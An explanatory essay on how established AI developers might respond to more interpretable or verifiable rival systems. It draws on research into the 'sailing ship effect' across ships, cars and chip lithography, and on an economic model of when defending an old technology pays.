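# How established AI developers respond to more interpretable alternatives

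## Who are the established developers, and what are the interpretable alternatives?

The best-known artificial intelligence systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then produce text, code or instructions to other software, one fragment at a time. The companies that build them cannot fully explain how any particular answer comes about. A few smaller firms and research groups want to build systems whose reasoning people can follow, or whose behaviour people can prove stays within stated bounds. If those alternatives become good, the leading companies will have to decide whether and how to respond. Economists and historians have studied this kind of contest in older industries, but nobody appears to have tested their theories on AI developers, so applying them to AI is inference.

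### The incumbents

An incumbent is a firm that leads in the established technology. In AI, the incumbents are the developers of the leading language models. As of late 2026 there are three: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini).

Commentators disagree about whether there are still three leading developers. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that OpenAI's losses have left the field to Anthropic and Google. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are opinion pieces, and their disagreement matters little here because all three companies sell the same kind of technology. Pejic places Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok behind them, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon work heavily with other companies' models.

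A small firm with a more interpretable model has to compete with the established developers' money, computing power and distribution as well as their models. Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. In November Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its stock market listing and a private placement, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Parekh counts about $895 billion in computing commitments at Anthropic and about $750 billion at OpenAI. Google designs its own chips, runs its own cloud, and can offer a model to anyone who owns an Android phone or uses its search engine.

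### How they make a model

A model's architecture is its parts, how they connect and what passes between them. Nearly all the leading models share one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In outline, software splits the text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each list with a weighted average of information from the lists before it, so the list for "it" can pick up information about the noun it refers to. A second step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Throughout, the model multiplies the lists by numbers called weights, and a large model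 has many billions of them.

The weights start out random, and an algorithm, rather than a person, sets them in a first stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9.

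OpenAI treats a version of this number as its best measure of a model before any special training. Reading values off OpenAI's chart, Parekh estimates that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship in late 2026. New abilities appeared as it fell (fluent conversation, useful coding, later some serious mathematics), and according to Parekh, nobody knew in advance when they would appear.

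The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning, setting it tasks, scoring its attempts, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score might come from a human rater, another model, or an automatic test such as whether a piece of code runs.

Neither stage, in its ordinary form, encourages the model to organise its inner workings in a way a person could follow, since the loss measures prediction and the reward measures results. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, contrasted such models with ordinary software in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, saying that developers can't really design a model's specific behaviours and "instead, you're sort of growing it."

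### A refused loan

A made-up case shows how this can harm a loan applicant. A woman earns 3,000 a month, pays 1,500 a month on existing debts, and applies to two banks.

The first bank uses a short list of rules:

1. Refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income.
2. Refuse if the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year.
3. Otherwise approve.

Her debts take 50% of her income, so the bank refuses the loan under rule 1, and she can see why. She can also challenge the refusal. Of that 1,500, 400 went on a car loan that she finished paying last month, so the true figure is 1,100, or about 37%, and she now qualifies under the same rules. Anyone who thinks 40% is a bad threshold can argue against it, because the rule states it.

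The second bank pastes her application into a language model and asks for a decision. Suppose the application is 200 tokens long and the model has 8 billion weights, which is small by the leading developers' standards. Each token needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the model performs about 3.2 trillion arithmetic operations. It outputs "refuse" with a probability of 0.8.

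An engineer with the model's file could print every weight and repeat every calculation, but no line of the printout would state the rule about debts. The weights that affect the applicant's loan also affect unrelated tasks, such as conjugating French verbs, and the influence of her debts, if they had any, is spread across a great many weights. If the bank asks the model for its reasons, the same process generates more text. That text may well mention the debts, but nothing guarantees that they drove the refusal. The applicant can correct the car loan and resubmit, but this will tell her little beyond the effect of that one change.

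People call a model a "black box" if it is proprietary or if its calculations are too complicated for a human to understand, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) includes both in its definition. If the first bank kept its three rules secret, its model would be a black box, even though anyone allowed to see the rules could understand them quickly. The second bank's model would be a black box even if its weights were free to download. Disclosure is a simple remedy for secrecy. The alternatives to today's models are meant to address complexity, which has no such simple remedy.

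*The Secrets of Machine Learning* also argues that for high-stakes decisions one should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and doubts that such decisions ever require a black box. That position is credible for loans, where the data come in neat columns (income, debts, missed payments) and a few rules over a few columns may do very well. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a system that drafts contracts, fixes software and answers questions in forty languages, since nobody has a short list of rules that does those things. An interpretable rival to a large language model therefore has to be more elaborate than a list of rules for loans, and probably less transparent too.

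### Four ideas that people confuse

Suppose the second bank's regulator tells it to address the opacity. The bank might respond with any of four quite different projects, and a press release could describe any of them as making AI "understandable" or "trustworthy".

The bank could keep its model and study it with post-hoc interpretability methods, which try to explain a model after training that did nothing to make it explainable. Google DeepMind has released a large open set of such tools, and Axios quotes the company's description of them as "a microscope" for looking inside models. An engineer at the bank might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever an application mentions missed payments, suppress that pattern, and see whether the refusal turns into an approval.

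The difficulty is to know whether such an explanation describes the model or merely pleases the reader. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, illustrates this with a test on a system that recognises objects in images. Researchers scrambled the last layer of the network, which ought to ruin any true account of how it worked, and ran fifteen popular methods for marking which parts of a picture the output depended on. The methods went on producing plausible-looking results. (Adebayo runs Guide Labs, a company that sells an alternative to post-hoc methods, so he has every reason to pick the damaging cases. This one is a fair hit on the methods it covers. It doesn't by itself condemn newer tools that work differently.)

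Or the bank could replace its model with one that is interpretable by design, which means that its makers built and trained it so that people can read parts of the computation directly. The first bank's list is the extreme case, because people can read all of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanation of black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that the way forward is to design models that need no separate explanation. Among language models, the example is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which breaks each prediction into contributions from a large set of concepts plus a remainder. The remainder shows that "interpretable by design" is a matter of degree. Making a model readable may also reduce its capability or require extra computing, and whether these effects are large is one of the main disputes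 between the two camps.

A third project would be to prove something about the system. A system is verifiable if people can prove, or mechanically check, a stated property of its behaviour. The bank might want to prove that no applicant is ever refused because her income went up. For the list of rules, the proof takes two lines. Income appears only in rule 1, and a higher income lowers the ratio used in that rule. For a small neural network, a computer can sometimes establish such a property by searching the possible inputs systematically, without anyone learning how the network works. So a system can be verifiable even if nobody can read it, and a person may understand every step of a long program without having a proof that it never fails.

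*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the most ambitious version of the idea. It calls for three components: a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a strict proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. It holds only with respect to the world model, so the framework calls for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. That might be manageable for a bank's refusals, but an AI agent acting freely on the internet would require a model of much of the internet. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a related system, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

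The easiest project is output verification, which means checking a model's answers while the model itself stays opaque. The clearest example is in mathematics, where a model writes a proof in a formal language and a small, well-understood program called a proof checker confirms or rejects each step. If the proof passes, it is correct however strange the process behind it was, provided that somebody stated the theorem properly. At the bank, a clerk could recompute the debt ratio.

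Checking answers one at a time works wherever a reliable check exists, but it doesn't show whether the next answer will be right. Adebayo cites a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides that gave turn-by-turn directions with nearly perfect accuracy, so anyone checking its routes individually would have passed almost all of them. But when researchers reconstructed the street map implicit in the model, they found impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist.

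### What an incumbent can do about a rival

If a readable or provable system starts to win customers, an established developer can respond in at least seven ways, and it can combine them.

- It can ignore the rival. This costs nothing today, and it turns out to be right whenever the rival fails by itself.
- It can race, which means extending the performance of the technology it already has, so that the newcomer always seems a generation behind. When a firm improves an old technology deliberately, because a new one threatens it, the pattern goes by the name of the sailing ship effect.
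- It can retreat to the uses where the old technology still wins. A language model developer might leave credit decisions to readable systems and hold on to programming and conversation.
- It can absorb the rival's ideas. This is spillover, the use of the new technology's components to improve the old one, as when a developer adds a readable layer or a proof checker to an otherwise ordinary transformer.
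- It can fund the rival or buy it, whether to develop the technology, to hire the staff, or to keep either from a competitor.
- It can switch, and start making the new kind of system itself.
- It can seek rules that favour its own approach. A law that requires banks to supply "an explanation" of each refusal suits a company with good post-hoc tools. A law that requires the decision procedure itself to be readable would shut the same company out.

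Some of these responses are hard to tell apart from the outside. A developer may acquire a company as a first step toward switching or to avoid having to switch, and the two will look the same for a year or two.

### Why motive matters

Established developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, so they would be improving their models even without interpretable alternatives. Parekh reports that the two companies' best public models tie at about 174 on a capability index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, and that they charge the same list price for their top models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results from fewer output tokens, as one would expect given this competition. To count such progress as a response to interpretable challengers, we would need some sign that it would have been slower or different without them.

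The same problem is more awkward in interpretability research, because the incumbents are working on what the challengers sell. Axios reports that every frontier lab now has a team trying to find out what its AI is doing. Anthropic describes its team's work as a foundation for AI safety, and there is no particular reason to doubt its sincerity. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, as WGCU recounts, and they did so in 2021, when Anthropic had no product to defend. Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (whether a model keeps to its intended goals), also gives a practical reason for the work. Axios quotes him as writing that alignment audits are getting hard and that auditors will need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, to keep up.

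But a safety motive doesn't exclude a commercial one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, explains that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. In the filing's section on risks, as quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warns that if its models advance faster than its safety measures, the results could include safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, any of which could hurt the business. Lawyers write such passages partly to forestall lawsuits, so they are poor evidence of what motivates researchers, but they do show that the company sees safety, regulation and revenue as connected. Customers add to the commercial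 motive. According to Pejic, Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models through programming interfaces, and a business that has to justify its decisions, like the bank, may well pay more for a model that comes with explanations.

Anthropic could thus publish the same paper on Claude's inner workings in response to a rival, a regulator, a customer or a worried employee, and readers may not be able to tell which from the paper. The motive affects what a lab is likely to do next. A lab that does the work to hold off a rival has little reason to continue once the rival folds. A lab that does it for a regulator should build what the rule requires and little more. A lab worried mainly about safety should continue even if the rival folds or the rule is already met. It should also take seriously the possibility that another architecture is safer than its own, which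 would mean considering the most expensive response on the list.

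## Do established firms really improve an old technology to hold off a new one?

Established firms probably do this sometimes, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests, and researchers still dispute the sailing ship case that gave the idea its name. It is easy to document that old technologies often improve late in life. The sailing ship effect is the stronger claim that firms improve an old technology *because* a new one threatens it. Applying it to AI developers therefore requires evidence of why they made their improvements as well as when.

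### How a story about ships became a rule about firms

Gilfillan first told the story, in a 1935 history of ship technology, of how builders of sailing ships responded to steamships by making better sailing ships. By 1967 Ward was using the episode as a general description of how people working on an old technology react to a threat. In 1972 the economist Nathan Rosenberg gave the idea an economic meaning and added several cases in which work on an old technology picked up after a competitor appeared. *The legend about sailing ship effects* (Sick, Nienaber and colleagues, 2016) traces this history. Management writers then adopted the idea. *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) lists Rosenberg, Foster, Rothwell and Zegveld, and Utterback among those who claimed that the effect had been a significant source of innovation.

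*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) repeats three examples from a study by Utterback and Kim. Home iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators appeared. There were major innovations in steam locomotives when diesel-electric engines came in. Gas lighting became so much better and cheaper to run that it nearly bankrupted the young Edison company.

Each of these stories shows only that the old technology improved after a new one arrived. The storyteller infers that the new one caused the improvement. In *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle*, De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021) criticize scholars for taking the effect for granted instead of defining it. Their own definition requires that firms sought the improvements intentionally as the new technology emerged, which excludes an icebox maker who would have fitted better insulation anyway.

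### Sail against steam

Steam eventually became a threat to sail. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) uses records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915, and estimates that steam cut travel times by roughly 61 to 70 per cent, with larger effects in winter. Yet Hatton credits a 1956 article by Graham with showing that the sailing ship's greatest days were from 1850 to 1875, and that steam did not finally overtake it until the 1880s. Because sail flourished while a faster rival was emerging, people suspect that the sailing industry was deliberately responding to steam.

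Howells re-examined the history of two supposed model cases: sailing ships, and the alkali industry, where makers of soda by the old Leblanc process faced the newer Solvay process. He looked for evidence that firms had deliberately sped up innovation in the old technology, and found none in either case. A brief review of two further cases pointed the same way, and he concluded that the effect, if it happens at all, is likely to be rare. He thought these histories were easy to misread for people who know them only superficially. On one alternative reading, sailing ships and steamships mostly served different trades in the 1860s and 1870s, so the builders of sailing ships competed mainly with each other.

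Howells's second argument seems weaker. Sick and colleagues report that he considered the strategy irrational and doubted that firms had really intended it. But firms sometimes do irrational things on purpose, and this strategy may not be irrational. Sick and colleagues argue that sunk costs, know-how, loyal customers, and the products and services that have grown up around the old technology all make it worth improving. De Liso and Filatrella have built a mathematical model in which the strategy is profitable, though a model can't show that any real shipbuilder used it.

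Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, raises a more damaging objection. Drawing on quantitative evidence and a systematic review of maritime history, the paper found that the sailing trader modernised before the steamship became an effective competitor. If that is right, the original example does not show an old technology being improved in response to effective competition from a new one.

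Sailing ships were already improving before they had to compete with steamships for ocean freight. Kelly and Ó Gráda, in *Speed Under Sail During the Early Industrial Revolution*, used daily log entries from British, Dutch and Spanish ships between 1750 and 1850 to estimate how fast ships sailed in given winds. British navy and East India Company ships became considerably faster in moderate to strong winds after the 1770s. The first major cause was coppering, or sheathing hulls in copper, which spread in the 1780s. Later gains probably came from a steady evolution of sails and rigging. No steamship was carrying freight across an ocean in the 1780s, so coppering was not a response to that competition. Steam may still have prompted extra improvement later, but improvement during that later period needs comparing with the earlier trend before anyone credits steam with it.

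De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, ran a new statistical analysis of the same contest and concluded that the effect did occur. They describe about sixty years of competition that led to unexpectedly large advances in sail, and they say their result reverses that of the only earlier quantitative study.

Two quantitative studies of the same ships disagree about this, probably because they date the start of the threat differently. Mendonça dates it from when the steamship could compete effectively. De Liso and colleagues define it as starting when the new technology emerges, which is much earlier. For roughly its first fifty years, engineers had much to learn about steam and tried it out on rivers and lakes and in ferries and tugs. It became fit for long-haul freight only around the early 1860s. A much-improved sailing ship launched in 1845 might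 therefore be a response to steam under De Liso and colleagues' definition, but under Mendonça's it appeared before the threat existed.

Both dates are defensible. A shipbuilder can see a threat long before losing any customers, and so can an AI lab watching a small rival with an interesting demonstration. But counting from the earlier date makes the effect much easier to find, because it includes decades of improvement that might have happened anyway.

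### One dataset, two answers

The choice of statistical method matters as well. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, got opposite answers from the same data by changing the test. (This is the same Mendonça who in 2013 had found no effect at all in the original case.)

Their data cover the British merchant fleet from 1865 to 1914. For each year they divided total tonnage by the number of ships, separately for sail and steam, to get the average size of each kind. Size is a reasonable measure of progress here, because larger hulls carry cargo more cheaply and are harder to design. They converted the averages into annual growth rates and added the growth of Britain's economy as a control. The first test was linear:

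sail's growth this year = constant + *a* × steam's growth last year + *b* × sail's growth last year + *c* × economic growth last year + error

If sail followed steam in this simple way, *a* should differ clearly from zero. The estimate was −0.054, with a standard error of 0.103, so it was not distinguishable from zero. The influence of sail on steam was no clearer.

For the second test, they sorted the growth rates into five equal-sized bands, from very slow to very fast, and tested whether steam's band in one year changed the odds of sail's band the next. This can pick up a link that a straight line misses, for example if shipbuilders reacted only to unusually large jumps in steam. This time, steam's influence on sail was statistically significant (coefficient 5.47, standard error 1.96), but sail's influence on steam was not. They concluded that steam led and sail followed.

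This result is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Fifty years of data give 48 moves from one year's band to the next, spread over 25 possible pairs of bands, or about two per pair. The coefficient for sail's influence on steam was larger, at 7.07, than the one for steam's influence on sail, but its standard error was 4.03, so it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The conclusion that steam led and sail followed therefore rests partly on one estimate reaching that threshold and the other just missing it. The significant coefficient also indicates only that steam's past growth helps to predict sail's growth, not whether faster growth in steam went with faster or slower growth in sail.

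Even a strong statistical link between improvements in steamships and sailing ships wouldn't show that shipbuilders were defending themselves against steam. Damásio and Mendonça mention that builders could use the same new hull materials and framing methods in both kinds of ship. If those methods reached steamships a year earlier, the later improvements in sailing ships would look like a response to steam even if the builders of sailing ships had never considered it.

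The original case of sailing ships doesn't clearly support or refute the idea. Sailing ships improved a great deal, and some of that improvement clearly came before steam posed any threat. Builders may have made further improvements later because of steam, but tonnage statistics don't record their reasons.

### Car engines and electric cars

Modern industries leave better records. Sick and colleagues searched a global patent database for inventions in car propulsion from 1985 to 2012 and found 62,422 patent families, each a set of patents covering one invention. About half concerned the internal combustion engine, a third concerned battery cars, and the rest concerned hybrids and fuel cells. The researchers started in 1985 to include the years before California introduced its zero-emission vehicle rules in 1990.

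The combustion engine's share of patent families fell from more than 90 per cent in 1985 to about 60 per cent by 1995, while the share for battery cars rose from under 10 per cent to nearly 40. But from 1995 to 2008 carmakers filed more combustion patents, and the engine's share stayed between 60 and 70 per cent while the share for battery cars fell back to about 20. In 2008 there were still 2,445 new families for combustion engines against 1,019 for battery cars. Battery cars overtook combustion engines in 2010. Sick and colleagues call the years from 1995 to 2008 a temporary sailing ship effect.

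This is better evidence than a story about iceboxes, since patents record inventive effort directly and carry dates. But the dates don't fit the theory very well. Sick and colleagues cite other research showing that after 1995 the growth of alternative cars slowed and manufacturers withdrew some models, which they take as support. It could equally mean that carmakers returned to working on combustion engines because the threat had receded. When the threat returned and battery patents climbed steeply after 2008, combustion patents stayed flat. If fear of the battery car was driving engine research, one would expect that research to peak when the threat was greatest.

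Regulation is the other problem. A carmaker that faces an emissions limit has a reason to build cleaner engines even if no one else is building electric cars. Sick and colleagues admit that they can't separate the effect of the newcomer from the effects of regulation and fuel prices, and they leave open whether executives chose the strategy deliberately. They do document a long period in which an industry put most of its inventive effort into the old technology while a new one was available. That finding is useful whatever the motive was, because customers waited just as long.

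### The chip-making method that wouldn't die

Henderson's study of chip-making equipment is more detailed, and suggests that an old technology can hold off newer ones for decades without anyone setting out to defend it. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected cost and sales data for every product development project from 1962 to 1986. The old technology was optical lithography, which shines light through a patterned mask to print a circuit on a silicon wafer. The newer technologies used X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths and so should have been able to print finer lines.

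Experts had what looked like a physical argument that light was finished. The smallest feature a machine can print is

resolution = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and *k*₁ depends on such things as the lens's optical properties and the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating. In 1977 people in the industry took *k*₁ to be about 1 and the largest usable NA to be 0.167. With the light then in use, at a wavelength of 0.436 thousandths of a millimetre (microns), that gives 2.6 microns. With 0.24 microns, which they thought was about the shortest practical wavelength, it gives 1.44. They expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

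The suspicious number here is 0.167. Part of the reason for it was that the scanning machines of the day used mirrors, which are hard to make with a larger aperture. But part of it came from the customers. A larger lens also reduces the depth of focus, which is the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = *k*₂ × wavelength ÷ NA²

With *k*₂ at 0.5 and *k*₁ at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of 0.5 ÷ NA. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to leave themselves a margin of error. Setting 0.5 ÷ NA equal to 3 gives an NA of 0.167, so the supposed law of nature depended partly on chipmakers' working habits.

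As chipmakers improved their control of their processes, they learned to work with a ratio of about 1, which permits an NA of 0.5. At a wavelength of 0.24 microns, that lowers the limit from 1.44 microns to 0.48. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s and learned to make the larger lenses. Better coatings and controls then lowered *k*₁ to around 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings. By 1994 experts estimated the limit at about 0.2 microns and once again predicted that optical lithography had three or four years left.

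Chipmakers wanted smaller circuits because they run faster and cooler, and the lens makers were competing for their orders, so all of this could have happened without a plan to defeat X-rays. Henderson thinks that strategic incentives played some part, along with scientific advances and shared beliefs about the future, but her study doesn't isolate a response to the challengers.

The challengers still suffered, because the target kept moving. The first X-ray machines aimed for features of 1 to 1.5 microns, which would have been impressive in 1977, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 microns. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on the technology. The engineer Fabian Pease observes that X-ray and electron-beam systems both had better resolution than optical machines but failed to displace them. He draws the old lesson that a newcomer has to be ten times better.

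This suggests that predictions of a limit on transformers deserve the same suspicion as the 0.167 figure. They depend on assumptions about chips, training data and what customers will tolerate, and any of these can change. A firm with a more interpretable model may have to compete with transformers that keep improving, even if nobody at the leading labs has heard of it.

### Two other ways to get a late surge

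Daniel Snow, who studies technology transitions, has examined why old technologies often improve just before they are replaced. Rita McGrath summarises his 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article, with examples such as manual typesetting competing with computers and steel bicycle frames competing with aluminium. The conventional explanation was that managers felt threatened and invested urgently. Snow found two other mechanisms.

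In the first, the old technology gives up the markets where it performs worst, since customers there have the most to gain from switching. Its average performance then rises because those markets no longer count towards it. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 100 sailing ships might have 60 coastal vessels of 200 tons each and 40 ocean-going ships of 1,000 tons each.

| | Coastal ships (200 tons) | Ocean ships (1,000 tons) | Total tonnage | Average size |
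|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steam | 60 | 40 | 52,000 | 520 tons |
| After steam takes 45 coastal routes | 15 | 40 | 43,000 | 782 tons |

The average sailing ship has grown by half, although nobody has built or improved any. A plot of the average over time would show what looks like a burst of progress starting just as steam arrived.

The tonnage figures for the real fleet may have this problem too, since they also divide total tonnage by the number of ships. If steam displaced small sailing ships first, part of the growth in the average came from the loss of those ships rather than the building of larger ones. Some of the growth must still be real, because yards built enormous steel sailing ships around 1900. But the problem is a reason to look at individual ships, or at least at new ones, before drawing conclusions about what the builders were trying to do.

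In a second version of this mechanism, the improvement is real, because a firm that has left some markets can concentrate on the rest and learns faster there. Either way, managers may mistake the better figures for lasting health. McGrath gives the example of large integrated steel mills, whose results improved as mini-mills took over the cheap end of the market and left them selling higher-margin steel. The large mills eventually went through a massive restructuring.

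An AI developer's figures could mislead in the same way. If banks moved their credit decisions to interpretable systems, the developer would stop getting complaints about unexplained refusals, and its remaining customers would look more satisfied on average even if its own systems had not improved.

Snow's other mechanism is spillover, in which the incumbent borrows from the new technology. Spillover depends on the newcomer, so it is closer to the sailing ship effect than a shift in an average is. Unlike the sailing ship effect, it requires no special effort to beat a rival, because an engineer can see a good component and use it. The rival's work contributes to the incumbent's progress, so driving the rival out of business would cut off a source of ideas.

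Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied every firm in the carburettor industry over twenty years. A carburettor mixes fuel with air for an engine, and electronic fuel injection replaced it. Furr and Snow attribute the carburettor's last gasp to firms' efforts to innovate, reallocate and recombine. The second and third look like retreat and borrowing, but the first looks a lot like the deliberate effort that Snow had played down four years earlier. Because the study includes the whole industry, it does not select only cases where the old technology improved, but it is still limited to a single industry in which the old technology lost. Furr and Snow add that a last gasp can give incumbents false hope or can displace the threatening technology.

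Together with the cases above, this makes it plausible that a late surge of improvement in an old technology is partly a deliberate response to the new one, but such a response is a poor default explanation for the whole surge.

### Racing and retreat

In *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, Adner and Snow (2010) describe a firm that stays with an old technology as choosing between racing to keep it ahead of the new one and retreating to the customers who still prefer it.

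Adner and Snow argue that retreat can be a rational choice. Customers look much alike when they all buy the same technology, and their different needs become visible only once they have an alternative. The economist Peter Klein (2009) highlights two of their examples in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*. Hospitals kept one-way pagers because the low-powered signals work better around complex medical equipment and interfere with it less. Many audiophiles still prefer vinyl records to digital media for the sound. A pager company might never have discovered its advantage in hospitals if other customers hadn't switched to mobile phones.

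*When firms may benefit from sticking with an old technology* predicts that, in markets of this kind, the performance of firms that keep the old technology first falls and then rises as their competitors adopt the new one. These firms lose customers at the beginning. Later, after competitors have left, they face fewer rivals for the customers who still want the old product.

Furr and Snow's *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* adds a third option, which is to bridge the two technologies with a hybrid. In Adner and Snow's *Bold Retreat*, some firms redouble their efforts on the old technology because they lack the skills or money to switch, and others because they think the new one isn't superior.

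An AI lab could retreat and leave a market, such as lending, to a more interpretable rival, or it could race to try to keep all its markets by making its opaque model so capable that customers stopped caring about explanations.

### How to recognise a deliberate response

The disputes over ships, engines and lithography stem from a few recurring gaps in the evidence, which suggest four tests for any claim that an incumbent improved its technology to hold off a newcomer.

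1. **The improvement follows the threat.** Whoever makes the claim has to say when the threat began and give a reason for the date, since the dispute over sail may turn on exactly that. They also have to compare the rate of improvement before and after. If a lab's models were getting better at the same pace for three years before a readable competitor won its first large customer, then further progress at that pace is no evidence of a response.

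2. **The firm names the threat as its reason.** Board papers, internal emails and testimony are the best sources, because people wrote or said those things for purposes other than impressing the public. Public statements are weaker in both directions. A company may keep quiet about a small competitor so as not to advertise it, while a research manager may exaggerate the same competitor to get a bigger budget.

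3. **Spending shifts.** A rise in spending isn't enough when everything is growing. Suppose a lab spends 10 of its 100 million research budget on interpretability, and two years later it spends 20 out of 200. The amount has doubled and the priority hasn't changed. If it spends 60 out of 200, somebody made a decision. (Why they made it is still a matter for the other tests.)

4. **No other motive explains it as well.** For carmakers the obvious alternative is regulation, and for lens makers it is ordinary competition for orders. AI developers have both of these, and safety and customer demand besides.

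The fourth test is the hardest to pass. The leading labs are constantly racing one another, so a simple comparison over time will rarely settle it. Comparing markets would be more informative. Suppose a readable system competes seriously in lending but hardly at all in legal work, and regulators demand similar explanations in both. If a lab then improves its explanations much faster for lenders than for lawyers, the rival is a good candidate for the cause, but if it improves them equally, the rival probably had little to do with it.

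## When does holding off a new technology pay?

Improving an old technology costs money, and the improvement may win back too few customers to be worth it. Economists have modelled the conditions under which a firm that cares only about profit would deliberately defend its old technology this way. A lab that does so when those conditions don't hold probably has some other motive.

### Two technologies competing for one market

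*On technology competition* (De Liso and Filatrella, 2008) models an established firm and a newcomer that both pay for research. The newcomer overtakes the established firm, but later than it would if the established firm did not improve its technology. *Predicting one type of technological motion?* (Filatrella and De Liso, 2019) reruns the model with different numbers to test what determines the winner.

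Firm A sells the old technology and firm B the new one. Each technology has a performance score, P, such as the speed of an internet connection, and customers look at nothing else. The price and the total number of sales never change. Each firm chooses its research spending to maximise

profit next period = (p − c) × q − R × (1 + r)

where p is the price, c the cost of making one unit, q the number of units the firm sells, R its research spending, and r the interest rate on the money it borrows for research. That spending improves the technology by

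gain in P = R × γ × exp(−L ÷ (L − P))

Here γ measures how efficiently the firm turns money into performance, and L is the technology's physical ceiling. The exponential term makes research less productive as P approaches L. The term is 0.37 when P is close to zero, 0.14 when P is half of L, and about 0.00005 when P is nine-tenths of L.

Performance then decides who gets the customers:

A's market share = P_A ÷ (P_A + P_B)

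From these pieces one can work out when A stops spending. Let M be the value of the whole market, meaning the profit margin on a unit times all the units that both firms sell. One more unit of research raises A's performance by γ_A × exp(−L_A ÷ (L_A − P_A)). Each unit of performance raises A's share by P_B ÷ (P_A + P_B)², which is the slope of the share formula. Multiplying the two together and then by M gives A's extra income, and A keeps spending until that income only just covers the cost of the research with interest:

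M × P_B × γ_A × exp(−L_A ÷ (L_A − P_A)) ÷ (P_A + P_B)² = 1 + r_A

B's condition is the same with the letters swapped. (Filatrella and De Liso's printed equations seem to have a sign wrong at this step, because they make research cheaper as the ceiling approaches. The version above follows from their own starting assumptions and reproduces their results.)

In their main case, the new technology's ceiling is 5 and the old one's is 1, both firms have an efficiency of 2.55, and both pay 5% interest. With M set to 1, A stops at a performance of 0.179, less than a fifth of the old technology's ceiling, and B stops at 0.212, less than a twentieth of the new one's. Both stop this early because further research becomes unprofitable long before it stops improving performance.

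Defending an old technology can be profitable even if it loses the lead, as A's does in this case. If A starts at 0.1 and spends nothing, B stops at about 0.193, which leaves A with 34% of the market. If A does its research, it ends with 46%. The research costs A about 0.10 in total, including interest, and brings in an extra 0.12 in every later period.

### How strong the rival has to be

A's incentive depends heavily on how good B already is. The table shows how much income one more unit of research would bring A in the same set-up, when A's performance is 0.15. At 5% interest, A invests only if that income is above 1.05.

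| B's performance | A's market share | A's income from one more unit of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 1.31 |
| 0.30 | 33% | 1.16 |
| 0.45 | 25% | 0.98 |

With no rival, A already has every customer and gains nothing from a better product. Its incentive to improve rises as B gets better, peaks when B matches A, and then falls, because once A is far behind, it has to improve a great deal to win back even a little of the market. A invests only while B's performance is between about 0.06 and 0.39.

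The zero in the top row comes from assuming that prices and total sales are fixed, which means a monopolist can't charge more for a better product or find new customers for it. This assumption builds the sailing ship effect into the model, so the model isn't evidence that the effect exists. The model does give a reason to doubt that a small challenger would provoke much of a response, at least from a firm that, like those in the model, looks only one period ahead.

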